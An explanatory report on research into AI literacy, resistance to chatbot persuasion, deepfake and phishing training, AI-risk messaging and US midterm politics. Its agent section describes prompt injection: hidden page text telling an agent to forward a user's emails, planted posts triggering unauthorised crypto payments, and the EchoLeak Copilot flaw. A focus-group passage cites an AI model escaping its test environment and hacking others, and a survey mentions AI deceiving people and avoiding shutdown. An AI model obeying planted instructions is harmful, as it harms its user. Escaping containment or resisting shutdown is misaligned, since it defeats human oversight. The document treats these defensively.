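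### What design can do, what it costs and who controls it

Product design can reach people who would never take a course on AI, and it does not depend on their memory. It can also give them information that general knowledge about AI would not, such as that two other models rated this particular diagnosis as doubtful. The traffic light trial does not show whether design can replace teaching, because it included only doctors with at least ten hours of training. Marcoccia and colleagues say the effect of AI literacy on people's willingness to say "I don't know" still needs to be tested.

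The designs that demand more thought also take more time. Withholding the answer nearly doubled the time Bo and colleagues' participants spent on advice about the jars, relative to the time they had spent on their own first estimate. The disclaimer added almost no time. A hospital might accept the delay for a prescription that could kill someone, but few people would when asking a chatbot for a recipe.

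As with the Estonian lesson, rejecting good advice does more harm when the AI is usually right. In the jar task, withholding the answer cut people's use of helpful advice by 24 percentage points and their use of unhelpful advice by 28. If helpful advice were three times as common as unhelpful advice, withholding the answer would cause about 18 missed improvements and prevent about 7 cases of overreliance per 100 pieces of advice.

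Developers also have a commercial reason to avoid friction. People in Bo and colleagues' experiment rated GPT-4o's advice as less helpful with any of the three designs than without them, so a developer that added them could lose users to a rival with a smoother product. Apart from any effect on who is blamed for a mistake, a disclaimer is the easiest to add because it costs almost nothing and doesn't slow users down.

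Users who understand these risks can change some of their own habits. For example, a student can write down her own answer before opening a chatbot, and ask it for sources. But users need a developer, an employer or a regulator to change how AI tools are designed and deployed. Developers decide whether a chatbot expresses doubt, and deployers decide whether a doctor sees the AI's diagnosis before or after making her own, and whether to pay a second doctor to settle disagreements. Users also can't always avoid AI advice. When Marcoccia and colleagues displayed it automatically, as search engines now do with AI summaries, people stopped saying "I don't know" almost as completely as when they had to ask for the advice.

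## Whether knowledge reduces misuse, fraud and manipulation

Fraudsters and propagandists use AI to deceive people, and knowledge of AI could affect victims, wrongdoers and reckless users differently. Potential victims may learn to recognise a cloned voice or resist a manipulative chatbot. People who would use AI to hurt others may learn what the law forbids and what their victims suffer, but they may also learn new methods. Reckless users, such as someone who gives an AI agent access to her bank account, may learn what can go wrong.

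### Resisting a persuasive chatbot

*Train Yourself as an LLM* tested whether language models are less able to persuade people who understand how the models are made. Of its 274 American participants, 141 spent about 15 minutes playing the part of a model in training. They predicted the next word of a text, imitated sample answers and chose the better of two acceptable replies, as a model does when developers train it to suit human preferences. The other 133 watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI.

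Each participant then talked to one of three chatbots built on GPT-4o. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, one tried to get money by any means without naming a cause, and one recommended hotels while promoting some of them as "featured". People who had played the model had 42% lower odds of being persuaded, so if half of an untrained group were persuaded, about 37% of a trained group would be. The 95% interval runs from 65% lower to 4% lower, so the true effect could be very small.

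The training seems to have made people harder to persuade in general. Trained participants agreed less often to give money, both to the charity's chatbot and to the malicious one that asked for money for nothing. The researchers see signs of better judgment in the amounts. Among people who agreed to pay, the trained ones gave more to the charity ($72 against $63) and less to the malicious chatbot ($43 against $61). But that comparison leaves out everyone who refused, and the training had changed who refused. Participants also knew the money was imaginary.

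Trained participants rated their own AI literacy higher, but this did not explain their resistance, since people with higher ratings were no harder to persuade. The lesson included examples of manipulative text and showed how models use emotional appeals and personal details, so participants may have resisted because they recognised tricks they had seen minutes earlier. The trial cannot separate the effect of knowing how a model works from the effect of knowing how persuaders work, and it tested participants only in the same session as the lesson.

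### Spotting fake images and voices

Deepfakes are realistic images, videos or recordings made with AI. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, compared five short lessons on fake images. They randomly assigned 1,200 American adults to one lesson or none, and analysed the answers of 1,112. Participants then judged ten fake images and five real photographs, and 764 judged a new set two weeks later.

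| Lesson | Fakes spotted straight after | Real photographs recognised straight after | Fakes spotted two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 84% | 64% |
| Written tips on common errors | 69% | 83% | 68% |
| The same tips with example images | 74% | 80% | 68% |
| A game of finding the errors | 66% | 81% | 62% |
| Judging ten images with feedback | 60% | 84% | 64% |
| Explanation of how AI makes images | 64% | 84% | 64% |

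Only the two sets of tips clearly helped people spot fakes. The tips described errors such as merged fingers, impossible shadows and skin that looks too perfect. Reading an explanation of how AI makes images did not significantly help, probably because it did not tell people where to look. People who read the explanation did say they would share fewer of the fakes, as did people who saw the illustrated tips or played the game, but this effect had also disappeared two weeks later.

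Geissler and colleagues conclude that no lesson made people more suspicious of real photographs, but their test was inconclusive. People who saw the illustrated tips recognised a share of real photographs 4 percentage points lower than the untaught group did, with an interval from a 9-point loss to a 1-point gain. Two thirds of the images in the task were fake, which is probably a far higher share than most people see in a day. If the 4-point loss is real, the illustrated tips would cause more mistakes than they prevent when fewer than about 23% of images are fake.

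The advantage of both sets of tips shrank to 4 or 5 points after two weeks and was no longer statistically significant. About 130 people remained in each group, too few to tell whether a gap of that size was a small lasting benefit or chance.

Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, found gains that lasted much longer. They trained 524 people to recognise fake faces from one of five image generators. Some participants got a general lesson on all five, with a five-minute video and ten practice questions. Others got a shorter lesson on the errors of the generator that had made their test images. For faces made with GPT-5, the shorter lesson raised accuracy on single images from 82% to 94%, while the general lesson left it at about 75%. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, another generator, the general lesson lowered accuracy from 88% to 81%, because people began to call real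 photographs fake.

Five months later, 342 of the participants took the test again, and accuracy had not fallen significantly in any group. Some people may have remembered the images, which were reused from the first test, but results on new images were similar. Without an untrained group, Guo and colleagues cannot rule out that people improved for other reasons, such as seeing more fakes in the meantime.

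The more successful lesson also depended on knowing which generator made an image, and people seldom know that. Someone looking at a stranger's profile picture does not even know whether AI generated it. She would have to learn the signs of every popular generator, which the general lesson tried to teach, and then learn new ones as developers remove the old errors.

Training helps people less with detecting fake voices. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a large experiment in which listeners recognised 73% of fake recordings, and hearing examples first helped only slightly. In another study, people mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker's about 80% of the time. A parent who gets a call from her "son" would therefore do better to hang up and ring his usual number than to listen for flaws.

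Awareness of fakes may even have made people worse at recognising real speech. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, ran an online game in which 1,768 people judged whether recordings were real, and compared the results with the same game in 2021. Accuracy on fakes fell only from 73% to 71%, although the technology had improved greatly, while accuracy on real recordings fell from 73% to 64%. They interpret this as growing distrust of all recorded speech. That fits the Estonian trial, where a lesson on ChatGPT's weaknesses led pupils to reject more of its right answers. But some of the real recordings in the later game came from collections published after 2021 and may simply have sounded less natural.

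The game told players after each recording whether they had been right. Accuracy was 67% in the first five rounds and 71% among people who had played more than 15, and it stopped rising after about 20 rounds. That small gain may partly reflect weaker players giving up. A detection program classified 94.5% of the same recordings correctly, although Müller and Choong warn that such programs often fail on fakes from systems they were not trained on.

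### Learning from a chatbot that checks the news

People who cannot spot a fake can ask a chatbot, and they might learn from its explanations. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, tested this on 67 people in the United States and Britain. In each of three sessions over four weeks, participants judged four news items, two of them fake, each consisting of a headline and an image. They discussed the items with a chatbot that could search the web and was instructed to argue for the right answer. Then they judged the same items again, followed by new ones without help.

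The chatbot raised accuracy on the items under discussion by an average of 21 points, but participants did not get better at judging items without it. Their accuracy on new items, tested straight after they used the chatbot, was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because they missed more fakes. An earlier study by the same team, *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (2025), also found no learning within a single session. Its 80 participants were right about 60% of the time before using the chatbot, 90% with it, and 60% on new items afterwards.

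MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, an article from the researchers' university, says that people who relied on AI "actually got worse at detecting misinformation on their own". The evidence for that is weak. The larger drop in accuracy came near the end of the 40-minute sessions, when people may have been tired or bored. Accuracy at the start of each session, before anyone had used the chatbot that day, is a better measure of what people can do alone. It was 6.8 points lower in the last session than in the first, but the 95% interval runs from a 15.3-point fall to a 1.7-point rise, so it may not have fallen at all. The study also had no comparison group that judged news for four weeks without a chatbot, so it can't show how much of any decline the chatbot caused.

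The researchers had also removed every item that the chatbot got wrong, so deferring to it always gave the right answer and participants could not practise catching its mistakes.

MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?* reports that people were better at spotting fakes on their own after a chatbot had asked them questions than after it had given them the answer. But guiding questions also correlated (.46) with how well people spotted fakes before they talked to the chatbot, so it may have asked more questions of people who were already good at this. A trial that randomly assigned people to a chatbot that asks questions or one that gives answers would show whether the questions themselves help people learn.

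### Fraud training outside the laboratory

People in these experiments knew that some of what they saw was fake, whereas people usually encounter fraud while thinking about something else. The best evidence on training under those conditions concerns phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Employers have trained staff against phishing for years, so the research is further along than research on deepfakes.

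Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed eight months of imitation phishing emails that UC San Diego Health, an American hospital system, sent to 19,789 employees in 2023. The hospital system had randomly assigned the employees to five groups. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link saw a training page on how to recognise phishing, while those who clicked in the fifth saw only an error message.

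The click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower in the training groups than in the untrained group. The wording of the email had a much larger effect. Fewer than 2% of employees clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but about 31% clicked on one about vacation policy, and the trained groups clicked on that one about as often as the untrained group. Over the eight months, 56% of all employees clicked at least once.

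Employees ended more than half of their visits to the training pages within 10 seconds and completed only 24% of them. In some laboratory studies, volunteers spend several minutes on such material, which may be why training looks much more effective there than in workplaces.

The 1.7-point figure probably understates the training's effect on employees who saw it, because it also counts those in the training groups who had never clicked and so never saw it. It is still the right figure for an employer deciding whether to buy the training, since the product only reaches people who click.

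Employees who finished an interactive exercise later had 19% lower odds of clicking than others in the interactive groups. Ho and colleagues think the exercise may have taught them something, because people who finished a static page of advice did no better afterwards. But the exercise required answering every question, while the static page required only clicking a button at the bottom, so finishing the exercise may just have been a better sign of a careful person.

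The hospital group also requires a security course every year. Employees who had taken it within the past month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year earlier. The analysis did not compare them with employees who hadn't taken the course, so this could mean either that the course does nothing or that its effect does not fade. Ho and colleagues think the first explanation is more likely, because earlier studies found that the benefits of such courses disappear within months.

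*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), a 15-month study of more than 14,000 employees at one company, found that training people after they clicked on a phishing email could make them more likely to fall for later ones. It also found that employees' reports of suspicious emails enabled the company to detect new attacks quickly. A few alert people are enough to report an attack, but preventing every click would require everyone to be alert all the time. Lessons on AI fraud could therefore do more good by teaching employees where to report a suspicious call than by trying to teach them all to recognise fake voices.

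Two studies of fraud against the public also differ in whom they reached. *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* (2024) found no sign that a mass message from a large Danish bank to customers over 40 worked. *Calling all fraud fighters* reports a randomised trial in which the United States Postal Inspection Service mailed messages to people who had already fallen for mail fraud. The messages addressed the weaknesses that lead people to respond to scams, and encouraged recipients to resist and report them. Over four months, the share of the 2,253 participants who fell for another mail scam was five percentage points lower among those who got the messages. Past victims are at much higher risk than the average bank customer, so a warning can prevent more fraud among them, and they may also be more willing to listen. Neither study involved AI, but voice cloning can be used to commit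 existing kinds of fraud.

Practice with realistic scams may prepare people better than general advice. *Experiencer, Helper, or Observer* (2026) reports that older adults who took part in simulated scams, in which language models played some of the roles, became better at identifying signs of fraud than a control group. The phishing results are a reason for caution, because signs of fraud are easier to identify in an exercise than during a frightening phone call.

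### People who set out to do harm

Trials that teach potential victims measure whether people detect or resist deception, not whether knowledge restrains deceivers. Whether it does probably depends on why a person does harm. A boy who makes a fake nude image of a classmate may think of it as a joke, without knowing that it could be a crime or how badly it could hurt her. A lesson on the law and on what victims go through might stop him. It would do little to stop a professional fraudster, or someone who already knows these things and expects not to get caught. Companies and lawmakers can take away the app that makes the images, which would hinder all of them.

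A direct test would randomly assign schools to give such a lesson or not, then ask pupils anonymously whether they had made a fake sexual image or been the subject of one. Counting complaints to teachers would be misleading, because victims who learn that they can complain will do so more often, so complaints could rise even as the number of images fell. For cheating with AI, a school could compare pupils' homework with what they write under supervision. It would also have to separate pupils who did not know the rules from those who knowingly broke them, since only the first group lacks information.

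Some lessons may also help wrongdoers. The role-play in *Train Yourself as an LLM* had participants produce persuasive messages about weight loss and showed them how models use emotional appeals. That knowledge is as useful for manipulating people as for resisting manipulation, though a fraudster could get the same material by asking a chatbot.

### Giving an AI agent too much access

An AI agent needs access to a user's accounts to answer her email or make purchases for her. This exposes her to prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in text that the agent will read. The attack works because a language model receives its user's instructions and the text it is working on in the same form, and cannot reliably distinguish which to follow.

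Suppose a woman asks her AI agent to find a cheap flight. The agent opens a travel page that contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI agent to forward its user's latest emails to a certain address. If the agent can read and send her email, it may do so. It then gives her a list of flights, which may be accurate.

*Agentic Literacy Debt* (Nama, 2026) describes two real cases. Attackers put instructions in public social media posts that caused agents built with OpenClaw, a popular consumer program, to make cryptocurrency payments their users had not authorised. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let a single malicious email extract an organisation's confidential data. In the first case, the users never saw the attackers' instructions, so the harm did not come from misjudging an answer.

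Ordinary AI literacy lessons teach people to check what a chatbot tells them. Nama argues that this rests on three assumptions that do not hold for agents: the user sees the output and can judge it, she can reconsider before anything happens, and she is the one who acts. An agent may take dozens of steps she never sees, and noticing a mistake afterwards won't reverse a payment or unsend an email. According to Nama, UNESCO's framework for teaching students about AI and two other major frameworks leave out how to delegate to an agent and supervise it. One of them is the questionnaire from which *Train Yourself as an LLM* took its ten questions, so a person could score highly on it and still give an agent unrestricted access to her accounts.

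Useful lessons would teach people who use AI agents to give an agent only the accounts a task requires, withdraw access afterwards and insist on approving payments themselves. People can follow these rules without recognising an attack, so they are easier to teach than how to spot text planted to mislead the agent. Lessons on chatbots also seemed to work best when people could apply them without knowing the right answer.

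Nama's paper makes an argument but includes no trial, so whether such lessons would change what people do is unknown. Product design also limits what a careful user can achieve. Nama writes that agents typically ask for access with a single "Allow" button, without explaining what the agent could do with the access or how to withdraw it. People get used to pressing the button, and the permissions often carry over from one session to the next. Hospital employees who closed a training page within seconds are unlikely to read a longer permission request much more carefully.

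A trial could give the same agent and errands to people who have been taught about the risks and people who haven't, let them choose which accounts to connect, and plant a harmless attack on a page the agent visits. It should count completed errands as well as successful attacks, because a user who refuses all access is safe from prompt injection but gets no use from the agent.

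## Experiments on messages about AI risk

Lessons and warnings are meant to change how people use AI, while campaigners on AI risk mostly want people to demand action from companies and governments. To achieve that, a message has to change what people believe, then what they support and finally what they do. In experiments, messages about AI's dangers have usually changed beliefs, at least for a few minutes. They have had less effect on support for rules, and there is hardly any evidence that they change what people do.

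### Whether more facts bring agreement

Risk campaigns often assume that people disagree with experts because they lack facts, an assumption researchers call the deficit model. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) tested it in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks*. They asked 1,540 American adults how serious a risk climate change was, and tested their scientific knowledge and ability to work with numbers. People with higher scores were very slightly less worried, with correlations of −.05 for science literacy and −.09 for numeracy, whereas the deficit model predicts that they would be more worried.

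Those weak averages combined two opposite trends. Among people with egalitarian, community-minded values, concern rose a little with scores, while among people who favoured hierarchy and individualism it fell. The two groups therefore disagreed most among the highest scorers. Kahan and colleagues argue that one person's opinion has no effect on the climate but can make her friends respect her less, so people who reason well use that skill to defend their group's position. Their study did not give participants new information, so it does not show that facts never persuade.

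AI did not seem to divide people in this way in late 2024. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) showed people in the United States, Germany and Italy statements about AI and automation. Responses did not differ significantly by political ideology or knowledge of AI. The statements mostly affected people whose earlier views they contradicted, which one would not expect if people were defending a group position. But the knowledge measure was crude. When asked how language models work, only 24% chose "prediction techniques" from three options, fewer than guessing would produce.

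Partisan differences over AI may be growing. YouGov's polls show fear of extinction from AI rising since 2023 among liberals but not conservatives, although the AI Policy Institute called partisan differences on regulation negligible in its June 2026 poll. If views on AI become a marker of political loyalty, giving people more information could start to divide them, as it did on climate change.

A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that people with high scores on a test of AI knowledge were more likely to see the risks of superhuman AI as good reasons not to develop it. But the test covered whether AI can deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down. Anyone who had read about those dangers would score higher, so the test itself partly creates the link.

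### What messages do to beliefs

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Reading about the threat to humanity raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.25 to 0.28 points on a five-point scale. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31 points, which was not significant after correction for the number of tests. These increases were 3% to 7% of the length of the scales.

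An hour of argument may change views more, but the evidence is weaker. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book, gave the talk, and Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the survey both before and after. They estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies go largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

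Most people (61%) did not change their answers. The 15 who had heard only a little about the topic raised their estimates by 12 points on average, while the 32 who had heard a great deal raised theirs by 3. Of ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. This fits the idea that an argument has the most effect the first time someone hears it, but these groups are very small.

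The audience was also unusually worried about AI. Before the talk, 93% agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, and their median estimate of the risk was about 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers in a 2023 survey. The study had no control group, and the speaker trying to persuade the audience was its co-author. Another 40 people completed only the first survey, and they may have found the talk less convincing. The results show that a persuasive speaker can alarm some interested newcomers for at least the evening of the talk.

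### From belief to support for rules

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read about AI's environmental harms, its environmental benefits or nothing. Reading about the harms lowered people's view of AI's effect on the environment by 29 points on a scale from −100 to 100. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies rose by only 5 points, which would fall just short of significance on an ordinary two-sided test. Both scales are the same length, so the two effects can be roughly compared.

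Support may have had less room to increase, since the control group already averaged 42 on that scale. But most people who changed their minds about the harm must have changed their support for the remedy only a little. The same text lowered people's stated intention to use AI by 9 points but had no detectable effect on whether they preferred an AI-enabled thermostat to a traditional one. It made almost no difference whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist. Both the positive and the negative messages left people feeling less informed than the control group, perhaps because they had not realised how much there was to know.

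Battiston and colleagues tested economic messages on a larger scale, with 11,418 people in October and November 2024. Participants read one of three statements by a fictitious politician, or none. In the pessimistic statement, the politician warned of job losses and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic one, the politician promised growth, and the balanced one combined the two messages. Among participants who read no statement, 64% said politicians should intervene on AI and automation. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points.

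The warning had less influence on which policies people wanted. All three statements, including the optimistic one, raised support for regulation, redistribution and education by similar amounts. Thinking about the subject for a few minutes may have been enough to make people favour action. When the researchers questioned 2,991 participants again about two months later, the groups did not differ in their demand for intervention or for any specific policy. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won the American election and Germany's government had collapsed, and these events may have outweighed any lasting effect of the statements.

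Knowing that a message raises demand for "regulation" isn't enough to know which rules people want. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* studied these preferences in December 2025 through a conjoint experiment with 14,239 people in seven countries. Participants chose between pairs of invented proposals whose features varied at random. Each proposal favoured either innovation or safety, put either governments or companies in charge, and applied either nationally or internationally.

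Respondents chose safety over innovation by 12 percentage points, or about 56% to 44%. They preferred government control and international rules by margins only about a quarter as large. So a warning that persuades people AI is dangerous could win their support for a safety rule without settling who should enforce it. The 12-point gap is also far smaller than the majorities in polls that ask whether people support safety standards, probably because the experiment forced respondents to give something up.

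Preferences varied by country. In China, the preference for safety was not statistically significant. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology companies, while people in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred government authority. Chinese respondents favoured national rules over international ones, and Americans had no clear preference. This is unhelpful to campaigners who want a treaty between the two countries.

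### From support to action

After the policy questions, Battiston and colleagues offered people three real Change.org petitions, one optimistic about AI, one pessimistic and one balanced. The table shows how each statement changed people's answers, in percentage points compared with the group that read nothing.

| Statement | Politicians should intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
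| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

The pessimistic statement increased demand for intervention but did not make people more willing to sign anything. The balanced statement also increased demand for intervention, but it made people less willing to sign. People who hear that the effects of AI are uncertain may think somebody should act without feeling that they know enough to join in.

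Almost 43% said they intended to sign, but only about 3% did. The polling company didn't allow the link to appear until the end of the survey, and by then some people had probably closed the page or wanted to be finished.

The researchers could not match signatures on the website to the statements people had read, so it is unknown whether the warning affected actual signing. Even with that match, the answer might have been unclear. In a group of about 2,700 people, a 3% signing rate means about 80 signatures, and an increase to 100 could easily be due to chance. Experiments on political action need either very large samples or an action that more people are willing to take.

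Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a trial to find out what turns concern about AI into action. Its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, described the problem as a "mobilization gap", and the organisation planned to measure both intentions and actions such as signing a petition. The trial, published in March 2026, had 3,467 British participants, and over a quarter of them signed a real petition for AI regulation. That is far above the 3% on Change.org, so people will sometimes act when they have just been given a reason and a petition. The overall figure doesn't show how many would have signed without reading about AI's harms. Signing a petition is also easier than going to a meeting or changing one's vote.

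### Whether to lead with extinction or present harms

Campaigners who want rules for advanced AI disagree about which harms to talk about first. The best-known evidence against leading with extinction comes from *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored moderately, and those about inequality, mental health and extinction scored low, with extinction last.

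Two of the paper's authors work for the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that tries to increase public concern about AI. The others work for Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. The test used maximum difference scaling, in which each person repeatedly sees four messages and picks the most and least compelling. This ranks the messages reliably but doesn't measure how compelling each one is in absolute terms, so one theme would have come last even if every message had appalled people or every message had bored them.

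The paper interprets the ranking as showing what would mobilise people, but nobody in the test signed a petition, contacted a politician or even reported a change of opinion. Its focus groups give a reason to doubt that jobs would mobilise people most. Participants cared about jobs but seldom connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* also found no clear preference between government and company control of AI in the workplace, though people preferred government control in policing and warfare.

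Social Change Lab's trial supports the low ranking for extinction but not the high one for jobs. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harms to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The top score of 100 suggests that the index is relative, so 14 would not mean that 14% of people would act. The rankings may differ because Americans and Britons differ, or because one question was about what people find compelling and the other about what they would act on.

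Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why extinction messages fail. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, they underestimate exponential growth, and they pay less attention to dangers that don't connect to their own experience. The researchers add that searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through years of extinction warnings and rose only in August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. The three reasons are plausible, but the experiment did not test them. People may also rank extinction last because they think it is unlikely.

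Some critics instead object that extinction messages draw attention away from harms already happening. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that fearmongering about existential risk was not constructive. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 response to the editorial, argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. On that view, people should not wait for proof that AI threatens humanity before discussing the threat.

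Hoes and Gilardi tested whether extinction stories distract readers from the present harms of AI, and found no consistent evidence that they do. In one experiment, people who had read extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of statistical significance after correction. In the next experiment, which had more people, they rated it 0.11 points higher. Participants in every group still rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe.

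This answers only part of the objection. A person can rate both kinds of harm as serious without having to choose between them, but parliaments have limited time and newspapers have limited space. Critics worry at least as much about what lawmakers and journalists neglect, and testing that would require tracking hearings and coverage. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants to sign a petition and measured their support for AI policies, but the main text of their article reports results only for beliefs about AI's risks and benefits.

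Extinction messages may do badly because most are abstract. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment, led by Tabi Ward, in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a short story about a harm from AI. Stories about one identifiable victim raised more concern than stories that described the same harm with statistics. The most compelling story was about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. It was the only one set in a hypothetical future; the others came from news reports. Readers can apparently take a future catastrophe seriously when it happens to a particular person, though a nerve agent that kills one person is easier to picture than the end of humanity.

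Describing a real incident might also help convince people. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026, in which people reacted to scripts as they listened. The first round's script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second round's script described an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Risks that had sounded like science fiction became plausible to them.

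These focus groups were small, and Engagious did not assign scripts at random. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, including a passage it revised to acknowledge how much AI risk sounds like a Hollywood film. In the first round, participants supported all six proposed policies, such as government testing and a way to switch AI off in a crisis, whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. Campaigners may not need to convince people of the extinction risk to win support for rules that would reduce it.

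The choice of message could still affect what kind of rule follows. Parents worried about companion chatbots may be satisfied with age limits, and workers worried about their jobs may be satisfied with retraining. Neither measure would do much about a developer losing control of a powerful system. None of these experiments tested whether people who join a campaign over children or jobs go on to support rules for the most advanced models.

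### Whether fear of losing control halved

One claim made in this dispute in 2026 is that extinction warnings have already backfired. The evidence offered is a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people, which is said to show that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. The survey's press release, *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), does not mention any such fall. Seismic questioned people in June 2025, so a two-year trend would also need an earlier poll with the same question.

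Seismic's own staff (Trippenbach and colleagues) write instead that concern about loss of control has held steady at around 60% in various polls, and they cite the Seismic survey as one of their sources. They also mention polls that suggest a decline in concern about AI harms more generally, but not one close to a halving.

A figure as low as 36% could come from counting answers differently. Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* reports a poll of 1,509 American adults in July and August 2025, in which 31% were extremely concerned about losing human oversight of AI, 27% very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. The share counted as "concerned" could be 31%, 58% or 85%, depending on which answers are included. Comparing one pollster's broad count with another's narrow one could show a large fall even if nobody had changed their mind.

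The polls of late 2026 make a lasting collapse in concern hard to believe. In September, Quinnipiac found 73% concerned about a threat to human survival. On Pew's broader question, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026 (TechSpot, 2026). Neither poll repeated the question behind the supposed fall to 36%, so they can't show that concern rebounded. YouGov's repeated question on extinction is the closest test, and it shows no large fall among liberals or conservatives.

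## What elections and legislation show about political pressure

By late 2026 most Americans worried about AI and wanted more regulation of it, but governments often go years without doing what most people want. Political scientists explain this mainly by the issue's importance to voters, the influence of organised interests and competition between parties.

### When governments follow opinion

Paul Burstein (2003) reviewed earlier research in *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* and found that opinion affected policy in about three quarters of the cases studied, with a stronger effect on prominent issues. Researchers tend to study prominent issues, so the share is probably lower for obscure ones.

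Pepper Culpepper (2011) argues in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* that companies usually get their way on technical issues that few voters follow, because lawmakers rely on the companies' expertise, but that they lose this advantage once an issue becomes prominent. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, compared 1,779 proposed policy changes with what different groups wanted. They found that the preferences of average citizens had almost no independent effect after accounting for those of affluent people and interest groups. Critics reply that affluent and average citizens usually want the same things, so average citizens often get their way anyway.

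Voters can use an election to choose a policy only if the candidates differ on it. In *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), Newsweek rated every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster). The two parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. They differed clearly only on data centres, which house the computers that run AI. Republicans averaged 3.64 on that issue and Democrats 1.97. A voter who wanted developers to test their models before release could not have expressed that simply by choosing a party.

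### Local votes on data centres

The clearest results of the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 came from local votes on data centres. Opponents of development won 40 of 41 local measures, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, counted 47 measures in ten states and found that opponents won all but the same one. By his count, restrictions won about 73% of roughly 260,000 votes.

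The results depended on how directly a measure concerned data centres. In ten advisory votes on whether residents wanted them, an average of 81% voted against. In five measures that changed only planning procedures, such as requiring a citywide vote on big developments, an average of 51% voted for the restrictive side. The exception among these five was in Harwood, North Dakota, where about three quarters of 430 voters rejected a rule requiring an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. They may have opposed the extra procedures without wanting a data centre.

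Such measures get onto the ballot where opponents have already organised. In Wilmington, Ohio, for example, residents collected signatures to overturn four rezoning decisions by their city council. Forty wins out of 41 therefore can't show how a typical town would vote, but national exit polls by NBC and CBS both found that 76% of voters opposed a data centre in their own community.

These votes also have a limited effect on AI. A town can stop a company from building there, which may delay the company or lead it to build elsewhere. The town cannot decide which models a developer releases or what tests those models must pass first.

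### How much AI mattered in the vote for Congress

The most quoted figure from the election comes from NBC's exit poll, in which 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. In other polls, the share ranged from almost nobody to a majority.

| Poll | What voters said | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor | 56% | Lundry |
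| AP Voter Poll | AI data centres were a crucial factor | About 25% | Lundry |
| TrueDot, 29 October | Data centres were the most important issue | 3% | Lundry |
| Cygnal, after the election | AI drove their vote | 1% | Mills |

The first two questions let a voter call many things important. In the NBC poll, 90% called government corruption important, 89% the cost of living, 74% the war in Iran and 73% immigration enforcement. Only 23% called AI and data centres crucial, and another 33% called them a major factor. Questions that allow one answer have the opposite fault, because they count a voter who cares a great deal about AI but slightly more about her rent as not caring about AI.

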